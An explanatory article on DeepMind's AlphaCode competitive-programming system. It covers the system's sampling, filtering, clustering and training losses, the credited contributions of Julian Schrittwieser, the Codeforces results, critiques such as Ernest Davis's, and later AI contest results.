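# Julian Schrittwieser's contribution to AlphaCode, DeepMind's competitive programming system

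## What AlphaCode was and how it produced a solution

AlphaCode was an AI system that wrote programs to solve programming contest problems. DeepMind, Google's AI research company, announced it in February 2022 and published the work in the journal *Science* that December. Earlier language models could complete short functions but solved only a few per cent of contest problems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) reported that AlphaCode performed at roughly the level of the median contestant.

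Julian Schrittwieser is one of the AlphaCode paper's 13 joint first authors. In ten years at DeepMind he also worked on AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a professional player at full-sized Go, and AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. He also worked on MuZero, which matched AlphaZero at those games without being given their rules. In October 2024 he announced that he was joining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

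### The contest and the Backspace problem

The contests took place on Codeforces, a website with more than 500,000 active users that hosts regular contests and rates its participants. Competitors typically receive between five and ten problems and have about three hours to solve as many as they can. They can check a draft against the example tests in each problem statement, which pair an input with its correct output. The contest server then runs every submission on a larger set of hidden tests. A submission counts as correct only if it passes them all within limits on time and memory. Contestants learn whether a submission passed, but not necessarily why it failed. Wrong submissions and elapsed time both carry penalties.

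Li and colleagues illustrate the task with a Codeforces problem called Backspace, which has a difficulty rating of 1500, a level they describe as medium. The problem supplies two strings of lowercase letters, *s* and *t*. Someone types *s* one letter at a time, and at any letter may press Backspace instead of typing it. Backspace deletes the last letter on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program must answer YES if this can leave exactly *t* on the screen, and NO otherwise. One input file may hold up to 100,000 such pairs, with up to 200,000 letters in total, and the program has two seconds. Trying every combination of keypresses would take far too long, because a string of just 100 letters allows 2^100 of them.

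AlphaCode's solution compares the two strings from the end. When the last letters match, it removes them and compares the next pair. When they differ, Backspace has to replace the last letter of *s*, and that keypress also deletes the letter before it, so the program drops both letters from *s* and compares again. The answer is YES if the program matches every letter of *t* and NO if *s* runs out first. Unused letters at the start of *s* don't affect the answer, because pressing Backspace on an empty screen changes nothing.

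In one hidden test case, the program must decide whether "wlclsnht" can become "ct". Working backwards, it finds that the final letters match. Next, "h" doesn't match "c", so it removes "h" and "n". Then "s" doesn't match "c", so it removes "s" and "l". The next letter is "c", which matches, and the answer is YES. The program is about 25 lines of Python and uses nothing more advanced than lists. Most of the difficulty is in noticing that letters disappear in pairs, which the problem statement doesn't mention.

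Results from live contests vary a good deal and each run takes effort, so for everyday comparisons Li and colleagues defined a measure that imitates the contest rules, called 10@k. It is the share of problems a system solves when it may generate *k* samples (complete candidate programs) per problem and submit at most 10 of them to the hidden tests. A problem counts as solved if at least one submission is correct. The system may choose its submissions using anything a contestant could see, including the example tests but not the hidden ones. The limit of 10 stands in for the penalty on wrong submissions. To make the estimates less noisy, the researchers usually drew many more samples than *k* and averaged the scores of many random subsets of size *k*. A companion measure, pass@k, lets the system submit all *k* samples, so it gives the score that a perfect selection method would reach.

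### From GitHub code to a million programs

In the first stage of training, known as pre-training, AlphaCode learned from 715 GB of public code on GitHub as of 14 July 2021. The data contained about 86 million files in 12 programming languages. C++ made up about 41% of the total and Python less than 8%. The researchers cut each file at a random point and trained the model to continue the code from there.

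The breadth of this material helped, even though the system wrote only C++ and Python. Li and colleagues compared several versions of a model with about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The version pre-trained on all 12 languages solved 17.3% of the test problems at 10@10,000. A version pre-trained only on Python, which also wrote only Python, solved 11.1%, and one with no pre-training solved 7.0%. After pre-training, the model went through fine-tuning, a second and narrower round of training on a collection of contest problems and human solutions called CodeContests.

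For each new problem, the trained model generated up to a million samples. A model given the same prompt a million times tends to produce many near-copies, so the researchers varied the prompt. Half of the samples were in Python and half in C++. Codeforces adds a difficulty rating to its problems, along with tags that name a useful technique, such as "greedy" or "graphs", but only after a contest has ended. AlphaCode's prompts used random labels instead, with tags drawn from the 50 most popular and a rating between 800 and 3500. Every prompt also included a line saying that the solution was correct, because the fine-tuning data contained failed human attempts labeled as incorrect.

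The tags changed what the model wrote. In a problem called Gregor and Cryptography, the program is given a prime number *P* and must find two different numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide *P*. No search is necessary, since 2 and *P* − 1 both leave a remainder of 1. The model solved the problem in 29 of 2,048 samples with the tag "number theory", compared with 9 with the tag "brute force".

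Although random tags could point the model to the wrong technique, they worked about as well as a problem's true tags when each sample got a new set. Li and colleagues tested this, again with the one-billion-parameter model and 1,024 samples per problem. The model solved 13.3% of problems with the true tags, 13.5% with new random tags for each sample, and 11.9% when all the samples for a problem shared one random set.

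This was the approach in 2022. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) instead train models on written-out reasoning, draw at most 200 candidates in a round, and use the scores of earlier submissions to improve the next round. AlphaCode had no such feedback loop. It wrote each program once, from beginning to end, and never went back to repair it. In DeepMind's announcement of the system, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), automatic sorting of samples takes the place of a contestant's debugging.

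### How the architecture made mass sampling affordable

AlphaCode was a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies nearly all large language models. Generating a million programs per problem is practical only if each one takes little compute, and two features of AlphaCode's design reduced the amount needed.

Most such models consist of a decoder alone, which handles the prompt and the answer as one sequence. AlphaCode had a separate encoder to read the problem statement and a decoder to write the program. The decoder is slower because it produces one token (a word or fragment of code) at a time and must run again for each, while the encoder can process the whole statement at once. Li and colleagues therefore put most of the layers in the decoder; the one-billion-parameter version had 5 in the encoder and 30 in the decoder. Problem statements are on average twice as long as their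 solutions, so the encoder had room for 1,536 tokens and the decoder for 768. A comparable decoder-only model had to process a sequence of 2,304 tokens through 40 layers.

The other saving came from multi-query attention, which the researcher Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019. Attention lets a transformer use earlier tokens when it produces a new one. Each earlier token has a key, which the model compares with a query from the current position, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. A standard transformer runs many of these comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own keys and values. The model has to keep all the keys and values in memory and read them for every token it writes, and this memory use is the main limit on sampling speed. Multi-query attention keeps a separate query for each head but lets the heads share keys and values. In the one-billion-parameter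 AlphaCode, 11 heads shared a single set, which cut the memory needed for keys and values to an eleventh and left room to write more programs at once. The largest model, with 41 billion parameters, had 16 sets for 48 heads, a threefold reduction.

Li and colleagues measured both savings by removing one feature at a time. The speeds below are for a single TPU, Google's specialised AI chip, and the chip-hours are calculated from those speeds by division.

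| Version (about 1 billion parameters) | Samples per second | Chip-hours per million samples | Problems solved, 10@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 4.74 | 59 | 17.3% |
| Decoder only | 1.23 | 226 | 18.5% |
| Standard attention | 0.37 | 751 | 17.0% |

The decoder-only model solved slightly more problems from the same number of samples, although it had also been trained on 50% more tokens. On equal hardware, AlphaCode could draw almost four samples in the time the decoder-only model took to draw one. AlphaCode was also thirteen times faster than a version with standard attention, with no visible loss in quality.

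### From a million programs to ten

AlphaCode ran every sample on the example tests and discarded those that failed. This step, called filtering, removed about 99% of samples. When the researchers drew a million samples per problem from the 41-billion-parameter model, an average of 0.73% passed, leaving roughly 7,300 programs from which to choose 10 submissions. The pass rate varied widely between problems. On problems the model solved, 1.47% of samples passed, or about 14,700 programs, while on nearly 8% of problems no samples passed.

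AlphaCode could generate a correct program far more reliably than it could identify one. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, estimated in *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022) that without example tests the system's success rate would drop by a factor of about 100. He thought human contestants could still succeed in most cases with a little more work. His estimate is rough, but it fits the share of samples that filtering removed.

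Recognizing a correct program was hard even with the examples, because an incorrect program can pass them. Backspace has four example cases. A program that only checks whether *s* ends with *t* gets all four right, since "ababa" ends with "ba" and "aababa" ends with "ababa", while "ababa" does not end with "bb" and "aaa" does not end with "aaaa". But the program fails the hidden case of "wlclsnht" and "ct". Suppose that 1% of the 7,300 surviving programs were correct and the rest had errors like this. Ten random picks would then include a correct program with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or a little under 10%.

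Another drawback of picking at random is that many of the survivors are the same program written differently. To find these duplicates, the researchers trained a second model, starting from the same GitHub pre-training, to write new test inputs from a problem statement. The correct outputs for these inputs are unknown, and some of the inputs break the problem's rules, but they are still useful for comparing programs. AlphaCode ran all the survivors on the new inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs, a step known as clustering. In the Backspace case, programs that only compare endings would form one cluster and correct programs another, provided that at least one new input made their outputs differ. AlphaCode could then test hundreds of programs in the same cluster with a single submission.

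AlphaCode submitted one program from each cluster, from largest to smallest, up to the limit of ten. If there were fewer than ten clusters, it went back to the largest and chose a different program from it. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best. They suggest this may be because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct programs tend to behave alike and so end up in the same cluster. A common mistake can also produce a large cluster, and the correct program then has to be among the next nine submissions. Selection remained a weak point. AlphaCode's scores stayed well below pass@k, which means that for some problems it had written a correct solution but failed to submit it.

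## What the paper credits to Schrittwieser

In a contribution statement near the end of the AlphaCode paper, Li and colleagues credit Schrittwieser with work on "datasets, evaluation, model development and training losses, tokenization, visualisations, and paper writing". He is listed fifth of the 26 authors in both the preprint and the *Science* version. He had no leadership title; Yujia Li was the project lead and David Choi the technical lead.

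Most of his areas had several people working on them. The counts below come from going through all the entries in the statement.

| Area | Authors credited, including Schrittwieser |
|---|---|
| Model development | 11 |
| Paper writing | 10 |
| Datasets | 9 |
| Evaluation | 7 |
| Training losses | 4 |
| Tokenization | 1 |
| Visualisations | 1 |

The paper credits six authors with sampling and five with clustering, and Schrittwieser is in neither group. The entries are bare lists that don't show how much time anyone spent or who had which idea. The public announcement is even less specific, since DeepMind signed it "The AlphaCode team".

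When the announcement came out, Schrittwieser shared it on X as "our latest work" and linked to a brief summary on his blog. His X profile lists AlphaGo, AlphaZero, MuZero, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof and reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models. It doesn't mention AlphaCode, but the list ends in "etc", so the omission means little.

### The dataset and its tests

Li and colleagues name three components as critical to AlphaCode's performance: a large, clean dataset, an architecture that samples efficiently, and large-scale sampling followed by filtering. The dataset has the clearest link to Schrittwieser's entry. CodeContests contains 13,328 training problems, taken from Codeforces and two older collections. Each problem has, on average, about 920 human submissions in C++, Python and Java. Nearly two-thirds of the roughly 12 million submissions are wrong.

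After pre-training on GitHub code alone, the one-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode solved none of the validation problems, which the researchers used to compare designs, even with 13,000 samples per problem. After fine-tuning on CodeContests, it scored 17.3% at 10@10,000. In tests on an early version of the model, adding problems to the dataset helped more than adding solutions to each problem.

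To clean the raw submissions, the researchers merged duplicate problems, ran the Python and C++ programs on the available tests, and dropped those that passed fewer than 10% of them. They also expanded the abbreviations that contest programmers often define for themselves at the top of a C++ file, which made the code shorter and more uniform.

To keep the evaluation fair, the researchers also split the data by date. Many contestants publish their solutions after a contest, so a model trained on later material could have memorized the answers. All the training data was public by 14 July 2021, the 117 validation problems appeared between 15 July and 20 September, and the 165 test problems came later.

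To check that the split by date worked, they took one solution from each training problem and tried them all on the validation problems. These solutions solved 4.1% of the validation set under a random split and none under the split by date.

Another danger was false positives, wrong programs that pass the tests. Codeforces cuts off the displayed text of tests longer than about 400 characters, so many of the most demanding tests were missing from the data. The researchers made new tests by randomly altering existing inputs, for instance by raising or lowering a number or swapping letters in a string. They ran 30 correct solutions on each altered input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. For each problem, they stopped after 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time.

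Some problems still had too few useful tests. If every expected answer is YES, for example, a program that always prints YES will pass. In the validation and test sets, the researchers kept only problems with at least five hidden or generated tests and at least two different outputs among them.

They then picked 50 problems at random from those the one-billion-parameter model appeared to have solved, and checked one accepted program for each by hand. With the original tests, 62% of the accepted programs were wrong, compared with 4%, or two out of 50, with the new tests and the weak problems removed. Because the sample is small, the true rate after these changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, but the improvement is far too large to be chance. The same kind of check gave 60% for APPS, an earlier collection of contest problems, and 30% for HumanEval, OpenAI's set of short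 Python exercises. Those two figures come from far fewer samples per problem, which gives wrong programs fewer chances to be accepted.

Another 42% of the accepted programs had the right logic but were too slow for the contest's limits, so in total 46% would have failed on Codeforces. Counting these programs as correct inflates the solve rates on CodeContests. The researchers' checker also lowers the rates, because about a quarter of the validation problems allow several correct outputs and it accepted only the one that most human solutions gave. Neither the false positives nor the slow programs affected the later tests on Codeforces, which used the site's own judging system.

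### Tokenization and visualisations

Schrittwieser is the only author credited for tokenization, the step that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common keyword may be a single token, while an unusual variable name may be split into several.

AlphaCode's encoder and decoder shared a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. The researchers built it with a tool called SentencePiece from a mixture of GitHub code and CodeContests data, so that it could handle English problem statements as well as programs in many languages. The vocabulary affects how much text the encoder and decoder can each fit, and how many steps the decoder needs to write a program.

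He is also the only contributor credited with visualisations. Li and colleagues refer readers to a website where they can explore the model's attention alongside example problems and solutions, but don't specify which visualisations were his.

### The training losses

The paper credits Schrittwieser, Junyoung Chung, Nate Kushman and Rémi Leblond for training losses, and Thomas Hubert for "additional training objectives". Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, so the definition of the loss determines what the model learns. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, added up over the text. The team started with this loss for AlphaCode's decoder, applied it to human solutions, and made several changes.

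Masked language modelling trains the encoder directly by hiding some of its input tokens and having the model predict them from the text on both sides. Without it, the encoder would learn only through its effect on the decoder's predictions. Li and colleagues call this extra task essential for the quality of the encoder's representations.

Tempering was a defence against overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Before a model chooses a token, it gives each candidate *i* a score *zᵢ*, called a logit. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and tempering divides the scores by a constant *T* first:

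pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose two candidate tokens have logits one unit apart. With *T* = 1, their probabilities are 73.1% and 26.9%. DeepMind trained AlphaCode with *T* = 0.2, which widens the gap to five units and changes the probabilities to 99.3% and 0.7%. The model can therefore reach a low loss with small differences between its logits, so training pushes them apart less. The logits stay fairly even, which leaves more variety for sampling. Raj Dabre and Atsushi Fujita, who introduced tempering for machine translation in 2020, had recommended a *T* above 1.

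When sampling, the researchers divided the logits by a separate constant, which they set to 0.25 for the final system. In the example, this gives probabilities of 98.2% and 1.8%, a slightly more even split than in training.

The incorrect submissions in CodeContests contain useful code, but a model trained on them without labels would also learn to make mistakes. Value conditioning guards against this by labeling each solution as correct or incorrect. In value prediction, a small additional transformer reads the decoder's internal representation of a program during training and predicts whether the program is correct. AlphaCode used these predictions only as an extra training signal, not to choose its submissions.

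The last change, GOLD, addresses a mismatch between the usual loss and the aim of a contest. A problem may have hundreds of correct human solutions that use different methods, and the usual loss penalizes the model for giving a low probability to any of them. A contestant needs only one. GOLD is a reinforcement learning method that learns from a fixed set of examples, published by Richard Yuanzhe Pang and He He in 2020. It gives more weight to tokens that the model already considers likely. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters θ alters the loss most. Under GOLD, the gradient is

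∇L(θ) = −Σₛ P(s) ∇log P(s)

where the sum runs over the tokens *s* of the solution and P(s) is the probability that the model gives to each. The usual loss has the same gradient without the factor P(s). Since ∇log P(s) equals ∇P(s) / P(s), the usual loss reacts most strongly to the tokens that the model considers least likely. The extra factor cancels that effect, so the model can largely ignore solutions unlike its own and get better at the methods it already favours.

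Training was unstable with the factor in this pure form, so the researchers replaced it with the square root of P(s), with a minimum of 0.05. A token with a probability of 81% then has a weight of 0.9, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 0.1. The minimum applies to any token with a probability below 0.25%.

GOLD and tempering also interfered with each other. If GOLD took its weights from the untempered probabilities, these became more even as fine-tuning went on, and GOLD lost its ability to weight some tokens more than others. The tempered probabilities were too extreme at the start, because the pre-trained model had not been trained with tempering. The researchers therefore added a short training phase between pre-training and fine-tuning that used tempering without GOLD. After that, they could safely use the tempered probabilities for both tempering and GOLD.

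### How much each change helped

Li and colleagues tested these changes on the one-billion-parameter model, adding them one at a time to a plain fine-tuned version. They fine-tuned at least three models for each training setting and averaged the results on the 117 validation problems. The last two columns below refer to 10@100,000.

| Version | 10@1,000 | 10@100,000 | 95% interval | Gain in points |
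|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 6.7% | 15.2% | 14.3–15.9 | – |
| + Masked language modelling | 6.6% | 17.0% | 16.5–17.2 | 1.8 |
| + Tempering | 7.7% | 18.7% | 18.0–19.2 | 1.7 |
| + Tags and ratings | 6.8% | 19.3% | 18.1–20.0 | 0.6 |
| + Value conditioning and prediction | 10.6% | 20.2% | 19.6–20.7 | 0.9 |
| + GOLD | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.5–22.2 | 1.3 |
| + Clustering | 12.2% | 24.1% | 23.2–25.0 | 2.6 |

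At 100,000 samples per problem, the four steps that concern the training losses account for 5.7 of the 8.9 points gained. Their share falls as the number of samples grows, because clustering needs a large pool to select from. At a million samples, the four steps add 4.1 points and clustering adds 4.2. At 1,000, clustering adds nothing, and value conditioning and prediction add 3.8 points, the largest gain of any step.

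The training changes also meant the model needed far fewer samples. With every change except clustering, it solved 21.5% of the problems with 100,000 samples, while the plain version solved 19.6% with a million. The improved model also solved more problems with 1,000 samples than the plain one did with 10,000.

The gains for individual steps are less certain than the total, because each figure measures what a step added to the ones before it, and a different order could have split the total differently. For example, tempering and GOLD both affect how strongly the model concentrates on the most probable tokens, so GOLD might have added more if it had come first. To settle this, the researchers would have had to train several models for each of the 32 combinations of the five training changes.

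The validation set is also small. The full gain of 8.9 points amounts to about ten problems, and GOLD's 1.3 points to one or two. The intervals in the table cover variation from training and sampling but not from the choice of problems, so they understate the uncertainty about how the changes would do on a new set.

None of these figures measures Schrittwieser's own contribution. At least three other people worked on the training losses, and the test kept his tokenizer and the dataset fixed. His earlier work doesn't show which ideas were his either. Value prediction resembles the part of AlphaZero that learned to predict who would win from a given position, but Li and colleagues cite AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, as the precedent. AlphaStar's first author, Oriol Vinyals, was also on the AlphaCode team.

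## How AlphaCode performed and how the result was received

Solve rates on CodeContests don't show how AlphaCode compared with people. For that, the team tried it on recent Codeforces contests.

### Ten contests in December 2021

Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on all ten Codeforces contests from 1 to 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. They used the version that had scored best on the validation problems. It pooled samples from the 41-billion-parameter model and a 9-billion-parameter one. Because the contests were already over, the researchers simulated the timing, assuming that 7,500 TPU chips would draw samples throughout a two-hour contest. For each problem, AlphaCode would submit one program within about 14 minutes, five more by about the one-hour mark and the rest shortly before the end, or sooner if enough samples had passed the example tests.

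The researchers then worked out where each score would have fallen on the official scoreboard, including penalties. They did this three times, reshuffling the same samples and repeating the clustering. On average, 54.3% of participants finished ahead of AlphaCode, with 60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9% in the three runs. The results might have varied more with fresh samples or a newly trained model.

The result also depends on how fast AlphaCode is assumed to work. Its average ranking improves to the top 48.4% with no time penalties and falls to the top 77.2% with the largest possible penalties. Small delays matter because thousands of contestants solve the same few easy problems, so speed and wrong attempts determine their order. In one contest, AlphaCode solved only the easiest problem within ten submissions in every run. When it succeeded at the first attempt after two minutes, 47.2% of participants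 did better, compared with 91.2% when it took ten minutes and made four wrong submissions first.

"Median" is therefore a rough description. AlphaCode's average ranking was slightly below the middle, and its rankings in individual contests ranged from the top 20.9% to the top 73.9%. A middling place also did not require many solutions. By a count from the detailed results, AlphaCode solved 15, 18 and 17 problems in the three runs, or fewer than two per contest. Of the 15 in the first run, 12 had a difficulty rating of 1100 or less, on a scale from 800 to 3500. Li and colleagues mention that the system solved a problem rated 1800, but it did so only in one run, on its 92nd submission. The hardest problem it solved within the limit of ten submissions was rated 1700.

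The simulation also gave AlphaCode a small advantage. When a problem allowed several correct outputs, the researchers replaced the example output with the one most human solutions produced, which a live contestant could not have known. The change affected about five of the 23 problems AlphaCode solved in at least one run.

In the second and third runs, the researchers also lifted the limit of ten submissions, which the contest rules don't impose. AlphaCode's average place improved to 48.8%, but it made 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, compared with 2.4 under the limit. The same two runs averaged 51.4% with the limit, so the extra submissions improved the result by about 2.5 points. Comparing 48.8% with 54.3% exaggerates the gain, because the 54.3% average includes the weak first run.

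Li and colleagues also estimated that AlphaCode would have earned a Codeforces rating of 1238 by entering the ten contests in order. That rating was higher than those of 72% of users who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months, even though AlphaCode finished behind 54.3% of the field. The first percentage is a share of users, while the second is a share of places in a contest, so people who compete often are counted repeatedly in the second. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger users compete more regularly. If 280 of 1,000 active users were better than AlphaCode and each entered three times as many contests as the others, they would make up about 54% of a typical contest. Both percentages cover only people who choose to enter programming contests, so neither shows how AlphaCode compares with programmers in general.

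### What more samples achieved

The solve rate rose steadily with the number of samples. These are the results for the 41-billion-parameter model with clustering and ten submissions per problem:

| Samples per problem | Validation problems solved | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% | 29.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% | – |

Generating a thousand times as many samples raised AlphaCode's solve rate on the validation set by 13.2 percentage points, an average of 4.4 for each tenfold increase. Yujia Li told GeekWire that top programmers solve more than 90% of such problems with a single submission. At 4.4 points per tenfold increase, AlphaCode would have needed about 5 × 10^18 samples per problem to reach 90%, and the gains were already slowing.

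Li and colleagues found that larger models solved more problems from the same number of samples and also gained more from each tenfold increase in samples. A better model could therefore match a weaker one with exponentially fewer samples. With clustering, the one-billion-parameter model solved 28.4% of validation problems from a million samples. The largest model passed that level with between 10,000 and 100,000 samples, although each one took far more compute.

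AlphaCode solved mostly easy problems. With 100,000 samples, the largest model solved 69.5% of test problems rated 800 to 1100, 20.6% of those rated 1600 to 1900, and none of the 12 rated 3200 or higher. It was also weak at dynamic programming, a technique that builds an answer from stored answers to smaller versions of the problem. With 10,000 samples, it solved 8.8% of validation problems tagged as dynamic programming, compared with 25.0% of those tagged "greedy".

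### Reactions from competitors, researchers and the press

Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, had been sceptical because even simple contest problems often require inventing an algorithm as well as implementing it. He said the results exceeded his expectations and put AlphaCode at the level of "a promising new competitor". Petr Mitrichev, a Google engineer and one of the world's best competitive programmers, was "very impressed that AlphaCode could make progress in this area". DeepMind published both comments in its own announcement, and both men had helped with the project, Mirzayanov by allowing the evaluation on Codeforces and Mitrichev by advising on the paper. Even so, Mirzayanov's description fits AlphaCode, which usually solved one or two of the easiest problems.

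Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, an open AI research group, had no such connection, and told VentureBeat that DeepMind had improved these models "far faster than even I would have expected". He attributed the gains to clean data, large models, compute and "a whole suite of clever training tricks", with no fundamental change in architecture. That list includes the kind of work credited to Schrittwieser, on datasets and training losses. Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, found the result less surprising, and pointed out that a single missed test case can make a program fail disastrously, while a wrong word may not spoil a story.

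*Science* published a commentary by J. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, alongside the paper. GeekWire reported that he was most surprised that AlphaCode had no built-in knowledge of how code is structured and learned it from existing programs. He left open whether hybrid systems with more engineered knowledge could do better. SciTechDaily's *Rise of the Machines* (2022) quotes his overall verdict that AlphaCode performs "remarkably well on previously unseen coding challenges", regardless of how much it "truly" understands them.

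Some headlines overstated the evidence. The Verge reported that DeepMind said AlphaCode was "as good as an average human programmer". Davis objected that DeepMind had made no such claim. Professional programmers also have to write code that others can read and change, and Sam Skjonsberg, an engineer at the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that contest results show nothing about how easy the code is to understand.

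### Whether the programs were original and efficient

AlphaCode was trained on millions of human solutions, so Li and colleagues checked whether it succeeded by copying them. They took 50 C++ and 50 Python solutions that AlphaCode had written for 16 validation problems and found the longest stretch of text that each shared with the training data. Human solutions to the same problems overlapped with the data to a similar extent. About 3% of the human solutions had a match longer than 600 characters in CodeContests, compared with fewer than 1% of AlphaCode's. The shared text was mostly routine code for reading input. They also broke 50 of AlphaCode's solutions into fragments found in the fine-tuning data and saw no sign that it had copied the central logic.

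In *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022) compared 44 AlphaCode programs with 31,736 human ones. They selected 22 problems with a correct solution in both C++ and Python from the AlphaCode examples DeepMind had posted online. They split every program into overlapping runs of three tokens. To score the similarity of two programs, they divided the number of shared runs by the number of distinct runs in the pair, counting repeats, so identical programs score 1.

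AlphaCode's programs scored an average of 0.56 against their closest human match in C++ and 0.50 in Python. Only 3.3% of the runs in its C++ programs, and 8.9% in Python, appeared in none of the human solutions to the same problem. In four cases, an AlphaCode program exactly matched a human one, always on a problem rated 800. These matches aren't evidence of copying, because the problems appeared after AlphaCode's training data ended and a very short program can be written in only a limited number of ways.

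The same study found that many of AlphaCode's programs were slow. The researchers ran each one 100 times on inputs as large as the problem allowed, stopping after five seconds, and timed the most similar human program for comparison. The human program was significantly faster on 11 of the 22 problems in C++ and 6 in Python. AlphaCode's was faster on three in each language, by at most about 0.02 seconds. The timing tables show that nine of its C++ programs and five of its Python programs reached the time limit, although the text gives eight for C++. One C++ program used more than 8 GB of memory.

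Lertbanjongngam and colleagues attributed the poor performance to unnecessary nested loops and variables, mainly in programs for difficult problems. Yet four of the 14 programs that reached the limit were for easy problems, rated 800. The sample is small, and the researchers had to make their own large inputs, but Li and colleagues had also found many slow programs among those that passed their dataset's tests.

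### Davis's critique

Davis called AlphaCode an astonishing accomplishment but saw "a substantial component of monkeys typing Hamlet" in its method. He wrote that training had improved the monkeys a great deal, but that the system still needed a lot of them.

He was right that AlphaCode relied on the example tests. When Li and colleagues submitted ten random samples without filtering, the solve rate stayed flat as they drew more samples. But his estimate that success would fall by a factor of 100 is too high for easy problems. On one such problem, Mocha and Math, 12.25% of the one-billion-parameter model's samples were correct, so ten random picks would include a correct program about 73% of the time without any example tests.

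That share of correct samples is also far higher than random typing would produce. When the researchers replaced the story in Mocha and Math with a one-sentence description of the calculation, the share rose to 55.5%. When they reversed the task in another experiment, the share of samples that solved the original problem fell from 17.1% to 0.1%. These results show that the model was using the meaning of the problem statement, even if it needed many attempts on harder problems.

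Davis also argued that people had written the selection code by hand, with "little or no machine learning involved". This is true of filtering but only partly true of clustering, which used a hand-written rule to choose among the clusters but compared programs on 50 inputs generated by a trained model.

In March 2022 he also raised the concern that AlphaCode might have learned a single input layout and might fail on any other, because every problem he had looked at began its input with the number of test cases. Li and colleagues didn't test a new layout, so how well AlphaCode would have handled one is still unknown. They did find that removing the section that describes the input and output format cut the one-billion-parameter model's solve rate from 13.5% to 4.8%. The model evidently used that section, which it would hardly have needed if it had memorized a single layout.

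AlphaCode needed a million samples to solve 34% of problems with programs of about 20 lines. Davis thought it reasonable to expect the number of samples to grow exponentially with program length, though he warned that only an experiment could settle the question. A 200-line program, a standard assignment for a second-year computer science student, is ten times as long, so it might need (10^6)^10, or 10^60, samples.

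This means doubling the number of samples for every extra line, as though the model had a 50% chance of getting each line right. The estimate is extremely sensitive to that chance. If it were 99%, and errors in different lines were independent, a 200-line program would be correct 13% of the time, and ten samples would include a correct one about three times in four. Li and colleagues found that better models need far fewer samples, which was an early reason to doubt that the rate would stay fixed.

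### Contest results since 2022

Google DeepMind's December 2023 technical report describes AlphaCode 2, a successor that used Gemini models. It solved 43% of the problems in 12 Codeforces contests within ten submissions, which put it ahead of an estimated 85% of entrants. It needed about 100 samples to match the original's results with a million.

Later systems reached the top of the hardest human contests. The main ones are the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams, and the finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site.

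| Contest | AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI | 49th percentile |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | 98th percentile |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | OpenAI | 5 of 5 problems |
| IOI 2026 | Nemotron | 535.4 of 600 points |

At the 2025 ICPC finals, OpenAI's system worked under the same five-hour limit as the students and submitted its programs to an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Its score would have won the contest. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini's ten solutions would have earned second place. One of them was to a problem that no university team solved, according to Breuer's *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International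 Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (2025).

The AtCoder final was even harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes an exhibition match at an OpenAI-sponsored event. After two hours, the system had failed several times on two exceptionally difficult problems. It solved one after about three hours and the other before the end, and finished with 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. Two problems were solved by no human: the second of these difficult ones and one of the three easier ones.

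At the IOI in August 2026, a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron model also beat every human contestant. Ficek and colleagues ran it under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. Xu Qiwen of China had the best human score, 498.27 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026).

### Why the extrapolation failed

These contests test Davis's estimate only indirectly, because their problems are much harder than AlphaCode's but not necessarily much longer. The competitive programmer known as Psyho says AtCoder's finals feature problems that require a lot of thought and relatively little code. Time horizons provide evidence about length, because they measure the longest tasks a model can complete, in terms of how long the tasks take humans.

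The contests do show that the assumption behind the estimate no longer holds. AlphaCode couldn't repair its programs, whereas newer systems reason about a problem before they write code and can learn from failed attempts. Ficek and colleagues measured both improvements in a smaller Nemotron model on the 2025 IOI problems. Further training, which included written-out reasoning, raised its score from 130 points to 291. A loop that generated, evaluated and refined solutions then raised it to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3.

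Feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts a system needs. Suppose a program has ten parts, and each takes a million attempts to get right. A system that has to get all ten right at once needs about 10^60 attempts, which is Davis's figure, while one that can test each part and keep those that work needs about ten million. Real programs don't divide so neatly, and errors can be hard to trace to one part, but a system that can repair its work doesn't face the same exponential growth.

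Davis's point about dependence on tests has held up better. The Nemotron system improved its programs by evaluating them, and OpenAI's models could run code during the ICPC finals, as Willison (2025) reported. Systems have also continued to use a lot of computing power. OpenAI's AtCoder entry combined a model with software for scaling up compute during the contest. In all these contests, an automatic judge can determine whether a program is correct, so winning them doesn't establish how well a system would do on work where nobody has written the tests.

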